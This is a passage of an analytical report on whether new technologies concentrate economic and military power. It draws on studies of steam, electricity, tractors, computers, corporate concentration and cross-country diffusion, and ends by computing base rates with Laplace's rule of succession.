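A fixed cost is one that a firm pays no matter how much it produces, such as the price of a machine or the cost of writing a computer program. The marginal cost is the cost of producing one more item. If fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, the cost per item falls as output grows, which economists call an economy of scale.

Suppose a shirt costs $10 to sew by hand. A machine costs $90,000 a year, however many shirts it makes, and cuts the other costs to $1 a shirt. A workshop that sells 2,000 shirts a year would spend $46 on each one if it bought the machine, so it keeps sewing by hand. A factory that sells 100,000 buys the machine and spends $1.90. The factory now makes each shirt for $8.10 less than the workshop, though their costs were equal before and both were free to buy the machine.

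Suppose another company buys such machines and rents them out for $2 a shirt. The workshop's cost falls to $3 and the factory's advantage shrinks to $1.10. That advantage is still larger than it was with hand sewing, but by much less than it would be without rental. So it matters a great deal whether small firms can buy the use of a new technology in small amounts.

### Steam engines

Most American manufacturers in the early nineteenth century were artisans who worked with an assistant or two. *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2007) studies how steam changed this, using samples of several thousand workplaces from each census between 1850 and 1880. Over that period, the share of workplaces with steam power rose from 6.8 to 20.5 percent, and their share of workers rose from 17.7 to 50.9 percent. These figures imply that the average workplace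 with steam had about three times as many workers as the average workplace without it in 1850, and about four times as many in 1880.

Steam suited large workplaces partly because bigger engines produced more power from the same inputs. A plant with several boilers could also clean one while the others kept running. In 1880, 41 percent of steam-powered workplaces with at least 16 workers had more than one boiler, compared with 11 percent of smaller ones.

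Machines also led employers to divide work more finely. A government report of 1899 described two men who made a plough by hand in 118 hours of labour. A factory with 52 workers split the job into 97 tasks, used steam for 72 of them, and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) analysed the same report and found that steam and other inanimate power accounted for only about a quarter to a third of such gains in productivity. Much of the rest probably came from how factories organized the work.

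The census samples can't show that steam made workplaces grow, since a shop that was already growing had more reason to buy an engine. They also miss many of the largest plants of 1880, because the records for textiles, iron and steel have never been found. Atack and colleagues gave more weight to the few such plants they had, which is a reasonable but rough correction.

Steam power helped newcomers compete with the owners of water rights, even though it favoured large workplaces over small ones. A water-powered mill needed a suitable stretch of river, and the first settlers had quickly taken the suitable sites. At Lowell and Lawrence in Massachusetts, a single company in each town controlled the water rights. A manufacturer with a cheap steam engine could set up elsewhere.

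### Electric motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers replaced this system between 1880 and 1930 with electric motors that each drove a single machine. Electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing rose from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930 (Damron, 2025, *Gains from Factory Electrification*).

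Electric motors should have helped small manufacturers, because a workshop could run two or three machines without buying an engine and boiler. This worked best where the workshop could buy electricity from a power company and pay by the hour, much like renting a machine. Purchased electricity ran 36 percent of factory motor horsepower in 1909 and 64 percent in 1929, according to figures compiled in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

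The evidence on who gained is mixed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared the same industries across American counties. Electrification increased output and employment where firms were initially small, but where they were large it raised productivity without adding jobs. We would expect this if motors removed an obstacle to small firms' growth. It doesn't show that the smallest firms caught up, because an industry of small firms can also expand when one of them outgrows the rest.

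Access to capital also mattered. In North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, incorporated factories were more likely to electrify, according to the Cook Center's summary of *Gains from factory electrification*. Corporations could usually raise money more easily than other businesses, so the summary suggests that a shortage of capital held some owners back. Factories near hydroelectric plants were also more likely to electrify, whoever owned them.

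### Tractors

American farms had about 2.5 horsepower per worker in 1909 and 4.7 in 1923, when animals still supplied 42 percent of the power and tractors 17 percent. Tractors then almost completely replaced horses and mules. Census takers counted about 6.8 million farms in 1935 and about 2 million at the end of the century, while the average farm grew from about 155 acres to more than 400.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the shirts. A farmer could buy horses one at a time to match the land, but a tractor was a single large purchase that cost less per acre on a big farm, so a farmer who had bought one had a reason to buy a neighbour's field. Small farmers could avoid part of the cost by hiring someone with a tractor to plough their fields.

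Better factory wages in the cities also drew families off the land, especially during and after the Second World War, and they sold or rented their fields to those who stayed. The remaining farmers needed tractors to work the extra land, so bigger farms were a cause of tractor purchases as well as a result. Tractors almost certainly favoured larger farms, but we can't measure by how much by comparing farm sizes before and after tractors arrived.

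A rise in average size also does not mean that a few very large firms took over. If every surviving farm triples in size, the largest 1 percent of them account for the same share of the land as before, though the families who sold up have still lost their farms.

### A century of tax returns

Testing whether a few firms pulled away from the rest requires data on firms of all sizes. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) took such data from the annual reports that the US tax authority has published since 1918. The reports group corporations by size and give the number of corporations in each group and their total finances, without identifying any company. The economists therefore estimated the largest corporations' share by fitting a curve through the groups. Adding up the top groups gave almost the same results.

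The largest 1 percent of corporations owned 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. Over the same period, the share owned by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1 percent's share of them also rose, from 60 percent in 1959, when the sales figures start, to 80 percent in 2018. Sales are probably the better guide to who produces what, because assets include the loans that banks make.

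The comparison is complicated by the growth in the number of corporations, from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010. The top 0.1 percent therefore contained about 460 companies in 1930 and about 5,800 in 2010. If thousands of tiny companies register, the top 1 percent includes more large firms and its share rises, even if no large firm has grown. Kwon and colleagues therefore measured the top 1 percent's share within the top 10 percent, which tiny newcomers should hardly affect, and the share of a fixed number of the largest businesses. Both rose in much the same way, as did the top share of sales when they included partnerships and sole traders.

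The timing differed between industries. The table gives the top 1 percent's average share of corporate assets in each decade.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that concentration rose more strongly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and trade afterwards. For manufacturing, this depends on the measure. The top 1 percent of manufacturers already held 85 percent of the assets in the 1970s, so their share could rise by only 15 points more. The share held by the other 99 percent fell from 33 percent in the 1930s to 15 percent in the 1970s and 5 percent in the 2010s, a faster proportional decline after the 1970s than before. In services and trade, concentration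 clearly rose faster after the 1970s by either measure.

Agriculture is the exception, as its top share barely moved between the 1930s and the 1970s, while tractors replaced horses and millions of farms disappeared. The figures cover only incorporated farm businesses, of which there were about 10,000 in 1930, so they are weak evidence about the typical family farm.

### Tying the rise to technology

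The 2022 working paper version of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* tested whether technology explained when concentration rose. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann measured how much of each industry's investment went into research and into information technology. They reasoned that both require heavy upfront spending but can then serve any volume of production.

Concentration among restaurants began to rise around 1960, when the big chains emerged, and among retailers around 1970, when discount stores spread across the country. In food, clothing and chemicals, it sped up in the 1940s, after war production had encouraged larger-scale manufacturing.

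The statistical link between investment in research and IT and rising concentration is weaker than these stories suggest. When the share of investment going to research and IT rose by 10 points more in one broad sector than in another over the same twenty years, the top 1 percent of firms' share of assets rose by about 2.7 points more in that sector, on average. Among narrower industries the figure was about 0.7 points. These investment differences accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how much concentration rose among broad sectors, and 1 percent among narrower industries. Other factors must explain most of the variation, though errors in the old investment figures would also weaken the measured link.

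Causation could also run from size to research, because large firms may do more research or record it more carefully. The economists therefore looked at breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents but similar to many later ones. Industries with faster growth in such patents also became more concentrated, even after controlling for the total number of patents, so record-keeping is less likely to explain the result. The article published in 2024 omits this whole analysis from its main text and contains no firm conclusion about the cause.

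### National chains and local markets

These figures show who produces goods across the country, not how much choice a customer has. For example, a hundred towns might each have one independent pharmacy until a chain opens a branch in every town and takes half the customers. The largest company's share of national sales then rises from about 1 percent to 50 percent, even though each town now has two pharmacies instead of one. If the independents later close, the chain has 100 percent of national sales and every town is back to a single seller.

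Kwon and colleagues cite research finding that, in recent decades, concentration in particular products or places did not rise, even as large firms gained market share nationally. Small firms can also have considerable market power. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) gives the example of a modest rental company near the University of Chicago with a near-monopoly in its neighbourhood. It probably has more power over its tenants than most Walmart stores have over their shoppers.

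A national chain can still have power that doesn't show up in any local market, for instance over suppliers or over politicians who want its jobs. The national figures are therefore relevant to this report, though they don't measure what a competition regulator looks for.

### Computers and superstar firms

Computers could make firms larger or smaller. They make it cheaper for head office to supervise a distant branch, which favours large firms. They also make it cheaper to find and deal with outside suppliers, so a firm can stop doing its own printing or deliveries and become smaller.

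*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and three co-authors, 1994) found that American industries that invested more in IT later had smaller firms on average. By contrast, *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used census data on about 5,000 firms and found that IT investment increased sales and concentration, with smaller and less certain effects on employment.

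Their explanation is that software lets a firm copy its best routines to every branch. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, introduced a digital system in its 4,000 stores. If such a system cost $4 million to develop, CVS would pay $1,000 per store, while an independent pharmacist would pay the full $4 million for the same system.

In an article about the study, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang report that an extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with about two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. The revenue gain grew with firm size and was statistically significant only for larger firms. A 1 percent increase in IT spending per worker was also associated with 0.03 percent more establishments, which fits the idea that software helps firms open branches.

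Good managers may both buy computers and make their firms grow. To deal with this, the economists used the share of workers in each industry who sit at work as an instrument for IT spending, because people who sit are more likely to use computers. But industries full of desk workers differ from others in ways that could affect firm size directly. For example, the growth of global trade hurt factories more than insurance offices. The comparisons of the same firms over time seem more convincing.

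The two sets of results can both be right. The 1994 study looked at average size across whole industries when many companies were buying more from outside suppliers, while the newer one follows individual firms from 2004 to 2013. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also showed, when they presented the work in 2025, that average employment per firm had fallen in manufacturing while it rose in retail, wholesale and services. Copying a routine across thousands of branches is useful to a shop or restaurant chain but less so to a company with one factory.

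Small firms can now also rent computing power and software over the internet, much as workshops once began to buy electricity. The IT data end in 2013, so they can't show how much this has narrowed the gap.

The best-known account of the wider trend is *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues. They found that the largest firms' share of sales had grown in many American industries since the 1980s. They argue that new technology and tougher competition let customers move to the most productive firms, which became "superstars". As evidence, they found that manufacturing industries with faster growth in patents became more concentrated between 1982 and 2012. On this account, concentration can result from competition, whereas some critics blame weak competition.

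### Law, trade and mergers

A group of economists at New York University attribute much of the rise in US concentration to weaker competition policy and business lobbying. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* sets out their main argument, which is that technology can't be the explanation because European firms had access to the same technology, but concentration and profits did not rise in Europe as they did in the United States.

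Data covering a longer period weaken this argument. Ma and colleagues collected official statistics for ten other advanced economies. In Germany, Austria, France, Switzerland and Denmark, as in the United States, the largest 1 percent of firms typically made about 50 percent of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent in the 2010s. A change in American law can't easily explain a rise that also happened in Europe. However, these figures cover whole economies over many decades, while the disputed comparison with Europe covers particular industries since the 1980s and includes profits, so American policy could still have made concentration worse in those industries.

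Kwon and colleagues tested the legal explanation within the United States by comparing changes in concentration with the number of cases the Justice Department brought against monopolies and cartels, and with its budget for them. They found no significant relationship. The test is not strong, because it compares four-year presidential terms and there have been only about twenty since the 1930s. As they acknowledge, officials may also bring more cases because companies are merging, which could hide an effect of enforcement. The better evidence against the legal explanation is that concentration rose both before the 1980s, when enforcement was generally tougher, and afterwards.

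Laws did affect the size of firms in some industries. Restrictions on banking across state lines kept American banks small until the 1980s, and the largest banks' share rose after those restrictions ended. In the late 1920s and 1930s, about half the states put special taxes on chain stores, which reduced the chains' sales there. The campaign for these taxes was largely over by the 1940s, but the big retail chains began to grow rapidly only around the 1960s, so the end of the taxes was at most one of the conditions for their rise.

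Trade is unlikely to be the main cause of rising concentration. American manufacturing was already becoming more concentrated in the first half of the twentieth century, when trade grew little relative to the economy. Kwon and colleagues also found that the top 1 percent's share still rose when they assumed that the largest firms made all exports and subtracted those exports from their sales.

They did not study mergers in detail, partly because economies of scale are themselves a reason to merge. But a merger that saves no costs raises concentration as much as one that does, and the two look the same in tax data. The data begin in 1918, after the great wave of mergers around 1900 that created companies such as US Steel. By one set of historical estimates, the hundred largest manufacturers already owned about 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909, and their share had passed 50 percent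 by the 1970s.

Technology therefore seems to be a major cause of the long rise, but not the only one. The strongest evidence for technology's role is that the rise happened in many countries and under many different governments. Evidence matching particular technologies to particular industries is weaker.

### Owners and workers

Concentration among firms can rise without changing how income is divided between owners and workers. If two equal firms merge and change nothing else, concentration rises but wages and profits stay the same. Concentration rose for decades before the 1980s, yet the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) did not fall in most American industries over that period. Profits per dollar of sales have no long-run trend either, and the gap in profitability between the top 1 percent of corporations and the rest has hardly changed.

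Since the 1980s the labour share has fallen, and it has fallen more in industries that became more concentrated. Autor and his co-authors attribute this largely to sales moving to more productive firms, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. Suppose one firm pays out 70 percent of its revenue in wages and a more productive rival pays out 50 percent. If they split the market equally, workers receive 60 percent of total revenue. If the more productive firm's share of sales rises to 80 percent, workers receive 54 percent, even though neither firm has cut pay.

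Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang also found that, within firms, a 1 percent rise in IT spending per worker went with a fall of about 0.1 percent in the labour share, most clearly in larger firms. Something similar happened earlier when North Carolina's factories electrified, as average wages rose but the labour share fell.

Ma and colleagues found that the largest 1 percent of employers had about half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, even as the largest firms' share of sales rose. They suggest that large firms grew by adding machines instead of people, except in retail and wholesale, where there was less to automate. If employers' need for workers gives those workers some bargaining power, as von Knebel argues, then a large firm that doubles its sales without hiring becomes stronger relative to both its smaller competitors and its employees.

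## The spread of technologies between rich and poor countries

The machines that helped large American firms outgrow small ones also spread unevenly between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, even though nearly every major technology reached nearly every country in that time. This is puzzling if having a technology makes a country rich, so economists have measured how much countries use each technology as well as when they first got it.

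### Counting use

The main source is CHAT, the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, which Comin and Hobijn (2009) describe in *The CHAT Dataset*. It covers 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003. Depending on the technology, it measures equipment (such as the tonnage of sailing ships), output (such as tons of steel from a given type of furnace) or users (such as households with cable television). Forty-four of the technologies are medical, and most of the medical figures come from the OECD, so they describe mainly rich countries. Comin and Hobijn also handle border changes inconsistently, treating Russia and the Soviet Union as one country but Yugoslavia and its successors as different ones.

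Older studies of how technologies spread usually measured the share of potential users who had adopted. That requires surveys, which few countries have, and it treats a company with one computer the same as a company with a computer on every desk. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) gives the example of card payments per person, which equals the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of payments each cardholder makes. This measure reflects both how many people have cards and how much they use them.

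Countries that have the same technology can differ greatly in how much they use it. Around 1910, cotton mills in many countries had spindles, but the number that each worker tended varied greatly, and the economic historian Gregory Clark found that this accounted for most of the differences in the mills' productivity. Uruguay had electricity in 1990, but it produced only as much per person as the United States had in 1949.

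### Splitting a curve into a lag and an intensity

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with data on both rich and poor countries that went back to the early years of use.

The method starts from a regularity in the data. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, a country's electricity output relative to its GDP rises steeply at first and then flattens. The curves for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya have much the same shape, but some lie further to the right and some lower. A curve further to the right means that the country started using electricity later (the adoption lag). A lower curve means that it uses less electricity for the size of its economy even in the long run (the intensity of use).

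The difficulty is that a late starter and a light user both have little electricity, so the level in any one year can't tell them apart. The slope can. In simplified form, and with Comin and Mestieri's average estimates, the curve is:

log(electricity ÷ GDP) = country's own height + shared trend + 1.4 × log(years since the country started)

The full equation also includes wages, because cheap labour lowers the cost of producing things with electricity. The last term adds about 14 percent a year to growth ten years after a country starts, but less than 3 percent a year after fifty years.

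In a made-up country, electricity output relative to GDP is growing 14 percent a year faster than the shared trend in 1940. The country must have started using electricity about ten years earlier, in 1930. Comin and Mestieri date the invention to 1882, so the lag is 48 years. A country that had started in 1890 but used little electricity would have a nearly flat curve by 1940.

A moderately low intensity score can mean a very large shortfall in kilowatt-hours. If a country's curve is a tenth as high as the Western average after adjusting for income, wages and the late start, its score is about 60 percent rather than 10 percent, because in the model a 1 percent increase in intensity raises a technology's output by about 4.6 percent. Late starters also have lower curves because they use older equipment, an effect the lag already accounts for. If Western countries had started around 1910, correcting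 for this effect would raise the score to about 65 percent.

The table gives Comin and Mestieri's averages for six of the technologies.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindle | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Tractor | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
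| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag is 42 years and the average intensity is 47 percent of the Western average. Comin and Mestieri's introduction gives 47 percent as the figure for non-Western countries, but the average in their results includes Western countries, whose own average is set at 100 percent. Without them, the figure is about 36 percent.

### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

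Comin and Mestieri then fitted a trend through the estimates by date of invention. For a technology invented in 1820, the trend implies a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, it implies lags of about 11 and 14 years, so the West's head start shrank from 42 years to roughly three. Over the same period, the intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 to 24 percent of the Western level.

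To see how these trends affected incomes, they put them into a model of economic growth. The model uses no information about actual growth after 1820, except that the best available technology improves fast enough to raise incomes 0.2 percent a year before 1765 and 2 percent a year afterwards.

Lags mattered so much at first because growth at the frontier had sped up. When the frontier grows at 0.2 percent a year, a country 42 years behind is only about 8 percent poorer than the leaders. At 2 percent a year, the same lag eventually leaves the leaders 2.3 times as rich. In the simulation, lags account for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the growing gap in use widened income differences by more than shorter lags narrowed them. Had the intensity of use stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of Western to other incomes in 2000 would have been almost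 the same as in 1820.

In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, the income gap between rich and poor countries grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9. They conclude that the spread of technology accounts for about 75 percent of the divergence. That figure is 2.95 divided by 3.9, and the same calculation would give 26 percent for a model with no divergence at all. Comparing only the increases, 1.95 and 2.9, gives about two thirds, which is still a large share.

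Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) used an earlier version of the method and reached a smaller figure, attributing at least 25 percent of the differences in income per head to differences in when countries adopted technologies. It covers 15 technologies. Because it measures only adoption lags, it leaves out the factor that Comin and Mestieri found mattered most in the twentieth century.

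### How far to trust the estimates

The main worry is that causation may run from income to technology. People with more money buy proportionately more cars, so poor countries may have few cars because they are poor. Comin and Mestieri's basic model assumes that a country twice as rich uses twice as much of each technology. When they estimated the relationship instead, use rose by 1.6 to 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in income. The gap in intensity still widened, but the share of the divergence that it helped to explain fell from 75 to 67 percent. They also use income to estimate intensity, so the estimates are not fully independent of the incomes they are meant to explain.

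The choice of sample may also affect the result. The study discarded about a third of the country-technology pairs because the estimated lag was implausible or imprecise, keeping about 76 percent of the Western pairs but only 61 percent of the others. The date of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity of use outside the West, so the trend describes individual technologies poorly. The widest average gaps are for combine harvesters, cars and tractors, all invented between 1885 and 1912, not for the newest inventions.

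Comin and Mestieri also do not know why the gap in intensity grew. They checked whether later technologies needed more capital or were more likely to produce traded goods, and found no such pattern. The growing gap is also hard to explain by characteristics of the countries themselves, because geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has converged.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito reported a seemingly opposite result in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. For a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4 percent a year, and convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both findings can be true because a late starter begins far behind and then catches up quickly as growth in the leaders' use slows, so the gap narrows for decades. Comin and Mestieri count this catching up as part of the lag,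 and their intensity measure covers the gap that remains afterwards. For a technology that is still spreading, though, that remaining gap is partly a projection.

### East Asia and mobile phones

Some poor countries did catch up. According to a strategy+business summary of their working paper, Comin and Hobijn linked the rapid growth of Japan after the Second World War, and later of Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, to quick adoption of technologies such as new steelmaking processes. Latin American countries adopted the same technologies more slowly and fell behind.

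Comin and Mestieri count Japan among their 17 "Western" countries, following the economic historian Angus Maddison. Japan was far from rich in 1820, so this classification puts one of the best-known cases of catching up among the leaders and makes the division between the groups look more permanent than it was. The four smaller economies remain in the other group, and giving them their own time trend did not change the results. Their success is still one reason not to assume that every country follows the averages. Asia's income per head grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1913 to 2000, faster than the 1.4 percent in the simulation, while Africa's grew more slowly than the simulation implied.

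Mobile phones are a different kind of exception. They reached the average country 14 years after their invention, compared with 49 years for landlines, and were used at 48 percent of the Western level, compared with 34 percent for landlines. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of countries, but mobile phones seem to have narrowed the gap left by landlines. Relative to Western levels, they were used no more intensively than electricity, although they took over thirty fewer years to arrive after their invention.

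That comparison is also out of date. CHAT ends in 2003, four years before the number of mobile subscriptions reached half the world's population, so it misses most of the growth in poor countries.

### Has the gap started to close?

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added recent digital and renewable-energy technologies to the data, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. Lags averaged 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, is based on this work. It agrees with Comin and Mestieri about lags but not about intensity, concluding that the gap in intensity "was first widening, now it is narrowing".

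This fits the older data better than it may appear to, because the gaps in that data were already wider for tractors and cars than for mobile phones and computers. A straight trend line through all the inventions can't show a reversal among the latest ones.

However, part of the narrowing may come from what researchers can count. CHAT counts mobile phone and internet users, and no country can have more than 100 percent of its people online. Once rich countries near that limit, the gap shrinks as more people in poorer countries get online, even if they use the internet less often or for less valuable purposes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reviews research on these "second-level" digital divides, which found that differences in frequency, purpose and skill persist after people gain access. More advantaged users spent more of their time on email and news, while less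 advantaged users spent more on social media and entertainment. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its Claude models also rises strongly with a country's income.

### Having a technology and using enough of it

Records of whether each country had a technology were quite informative when technologies spread slowly. Comin and Mestieri's 2014 survey describes such a record for 24 technologies in 1500, when European territories had 87 percent of them on average and territories in the Americas had 14 percent. For inventions of the late twentieth century, the same kind of record would show rich and poor countries almost equal within a few years, even where poor countries used the technology a quarter as much. People relying on it would conclude far too often that technology equalizes countries. Hariri and Wingender's weapons data also record only whether countries had each technology, so the finding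 that poor countries' armies have caught up in the number of technologies does not show that they have caught up in strength.

Equal access to a technology can even widen the output gap between rich and poor countries. *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation* (2025) uses a model calibrated to present-day countries, in which firms everywhere get generative AI for free. Adoption of modern technology rises by 12.3 percent in low-income countries and 8.8 percent in high-income ones, which narrows the adoption gap. But more firms in rich countries already use modern technology and can benefit from the improvement, so the output gap widens. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how poor countries could catch up in adoption while falling further behind in power.

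How widely an actor must use a technology to compete depends on the rivalry. A few dozen muskets were enough for Ngāpuhi against villages that had none, but Ukraine needed millions of drones against an army that was also making millions. Poor countries need to use a technology widely to catch up with rich ones, because the gap between them is in output per worker, and a few hundred tractors raise the output of only a few hundred farms.

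## Computing a base rate from the cases

The tractor appears in two rivalries, one between American farms and one between rich and poor countries. Mobile phones also appear in two, with different results in each. One verdict per technology would hide such differences, so the unit to count is one technology in one rivalry.

### Seventeen cases

In the table below, "concentrates" and "equalizes" describe the technology's probable effect by the end of the period. "Mixed" means the effect changed during the period or differed between places, and "unclear" means researchers measured something other than who gained. "Causal design" means the researchers tried to separate cause from coincidence.

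| Technology and place | Rivalry | Outcome measured | Period | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muskets, Gold Coast | State against state | Territory | 1680s–1750 | Mixed | Case history |
| Muskets, New Zealand | State against state (tribes) | Battles and land | 1807–1835 | Mixed | Case history |
| Industrial weapons, worldwide | State against state | Victory in 103 wars | 1816–2007 | Concentrates | Correlation |
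| Large armed drones, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh | State against state | Course of the campaigns | 2019–2020 | Concentrates | Case histories |
| FPV drones, Ukraine | State against state | Casualties and territory | 2022–2026 | Equalizes | Case history |
| Vehicles and helicopters, worldwide | Incumbent against insurgents | Victory in insurgencies | 1918–2005 | Equalizes | Correlation, disputed |
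| Small drones, Middle East and Myanmar | Incumbent against insurgents | Attacks and towns held | 2020–2026 | Mixed | Case histories |
| Mobile phones, Africa | Incumbent against insurgents | Deadly events | 2007–2010 | Unclear | Causal design, weak |
| Mobile phones, Iraq | Incumbent against insurgents | Insurgent attacks | 2004–2009 | Concentrates | Causal design |
| Industrial weapons, worldwide | Ruler against subjects | Democratization | 1820–2010 | Concentrates | Causal design |
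| Mobile phones, Africa | Ruler against subjects | Protests | 1998–2012 | Equalizes | Causal design |
| Facial recognition, China | Ruler against subjects | Unrest | 2014–2020 | Concentrates | Causal design |
| Steam engines, United States | Large firm against small | Size of workplaces | 1850–1880 | Concentrates | Correlation |
| Electric motors, United States | Large firm against small | Output, jobs, productivity | 1880–1930 | Mixed | Correlation |
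| Tractors, United States | Large firm against small (farms) | Size of farms | 1909–2000 | Concentrates | Correlation |
| Computers, United States | Large firm against small | Sales and concentration | 2004–2013 | Concentrates | Correlation |
| 25 technologies, worldwide | Rich country against poor | Income per head | 1820–2000 | Concentrates | Model |

Several of these verdicts are disputable. Drones widened Azerbaijan's lead over Armenia, for example, but in Libya they arrived with a Turkish military package that saved the weaker side. The Gold Coast row is classed as a case history even though Whatley used a causal design, because the study measured how many captives were shipped, not which state gained.

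The table has no row for the atomic bomb or the assault rifle, two of the most discussed weapons in the debate, because the datasets don't capture their effects.

New technology concentrated power in nine cases and equalized it in three, and the other five are mixed or unclear. The base rate for concentration is 75 percent if we exclude the unclear cases (9 of 12), 53 percent if we keep them in the total (9 of 17), and 68 percent if we count each as half. The choice of method therefore changes the answer by up to 22 percentage points, even if everyone agrees on how to classify each case. Draws cause the same problem in counts of guerrilla wars.

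### Small counts

Some rivalries have only one or two decided cases, and there a raw share is misleading. The only case of rich against poor countries concentrated power, but nobody should infer from it that technologies always do so. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. If k of n cases concentrated power, the rule estimates the probability that the next one will as

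(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule of succession assumes that the cases are independent and that, before we look at them, every value of the underlying rate p from 0 to 1 is equally likely (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). If the rate is p, the chance of seeing k concentrating cases and n − k others is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Averaging p with those weights gives the formula (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary cases, one concentrating and one equalizing, so the estimate starts at 50 percent and moves toward the observed share as real cases accumulate. For the 12 decided cases it gives 10 ÷ 14, or 71 percent.

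The next table applies the rule to different selections of rows. The shares and estimates leave out the undecided cases.

| Rows kept | Concentrate | Equalize | Undecided | Raw share | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 75% | 71% |
| State against state | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| Incumbent against insurgents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Ruler against subjects | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 60% |
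| Large firm against small | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Rich country against poor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Causal designs only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Outcomes after 20 years or more | 6 | 1 | 3 | 86% | 78% |

If we count only one kind of rivalry, the estimate is 50 percent for insurgencies and 80 percent for firms. Even the firms' record, in which all three technologies concentrated power, is weaker evidence than it seems. The philosopher C. D. Broad worked out in 1918 that if the first m cases all went the same way, the chance that all N cases will, including those m, is (m + 1) ÷ (N + 1). The firms' record therefore gives an 80 percent chance that the next technology will concentrate power, but only a 57 percent chance (4 ÷ 7) that the next three all will.

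Keeping only the studies with causal designs hardly changes the raw share, but the share then mostly describes phones and surveillance. All five studies concern governments facing insurgents or their own people, and four concern phones or cameras since 1998. Careful methods need fine-grained data, which are most common for recent digital technologies.

The last row of the table keeps the ten cases in which researchers observed outcomes at least twenty years after the technology reached the contest. The technology concentrated power in six of the seven decided cases in this group, compared with three of the five decided cases among the newer technologies. With so few cases, we can't tell whether this gap arises because weaker actors gain at first and stronger ones catch up later, or because all five economic cases, which involve firms rather than governments, are in the older group. Without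 the economic cases, the technology concentrated power in two of the three older decided cases, or 67 percent, compared with 60 percent for the newer ones.

The number of cases also depends on how we divide them. Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies fill one row because the income result comes from a single model of all of them. If we gave each its own row and scored them all as concentrating, the concentrating share would rise to 33 of 36, or 92 percent, without any new evidence.

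### Cases that resemble one another

Laplace's rule has a poor reputation because people have applied it where its assumptions fail. Laplace himself applied it to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years old, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. In a clearer example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11 in 12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81 in 82 chance. This is absurd because we already know that old people die more often than children, and because the years of one life are not independent trials.

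Historical technologies are not independent trials either. Two rows of the table use the same index of government weapons, three concern mobile phones, and all four rows on firms come from the United States.

Medical researchers have a standard way of dealing with this. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a trial of medical advice in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so 128 patients told the researchers less than 128 unrelated people would have. The effective sample size, meaning the number of unrelated cases that would carry the same information, is

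n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

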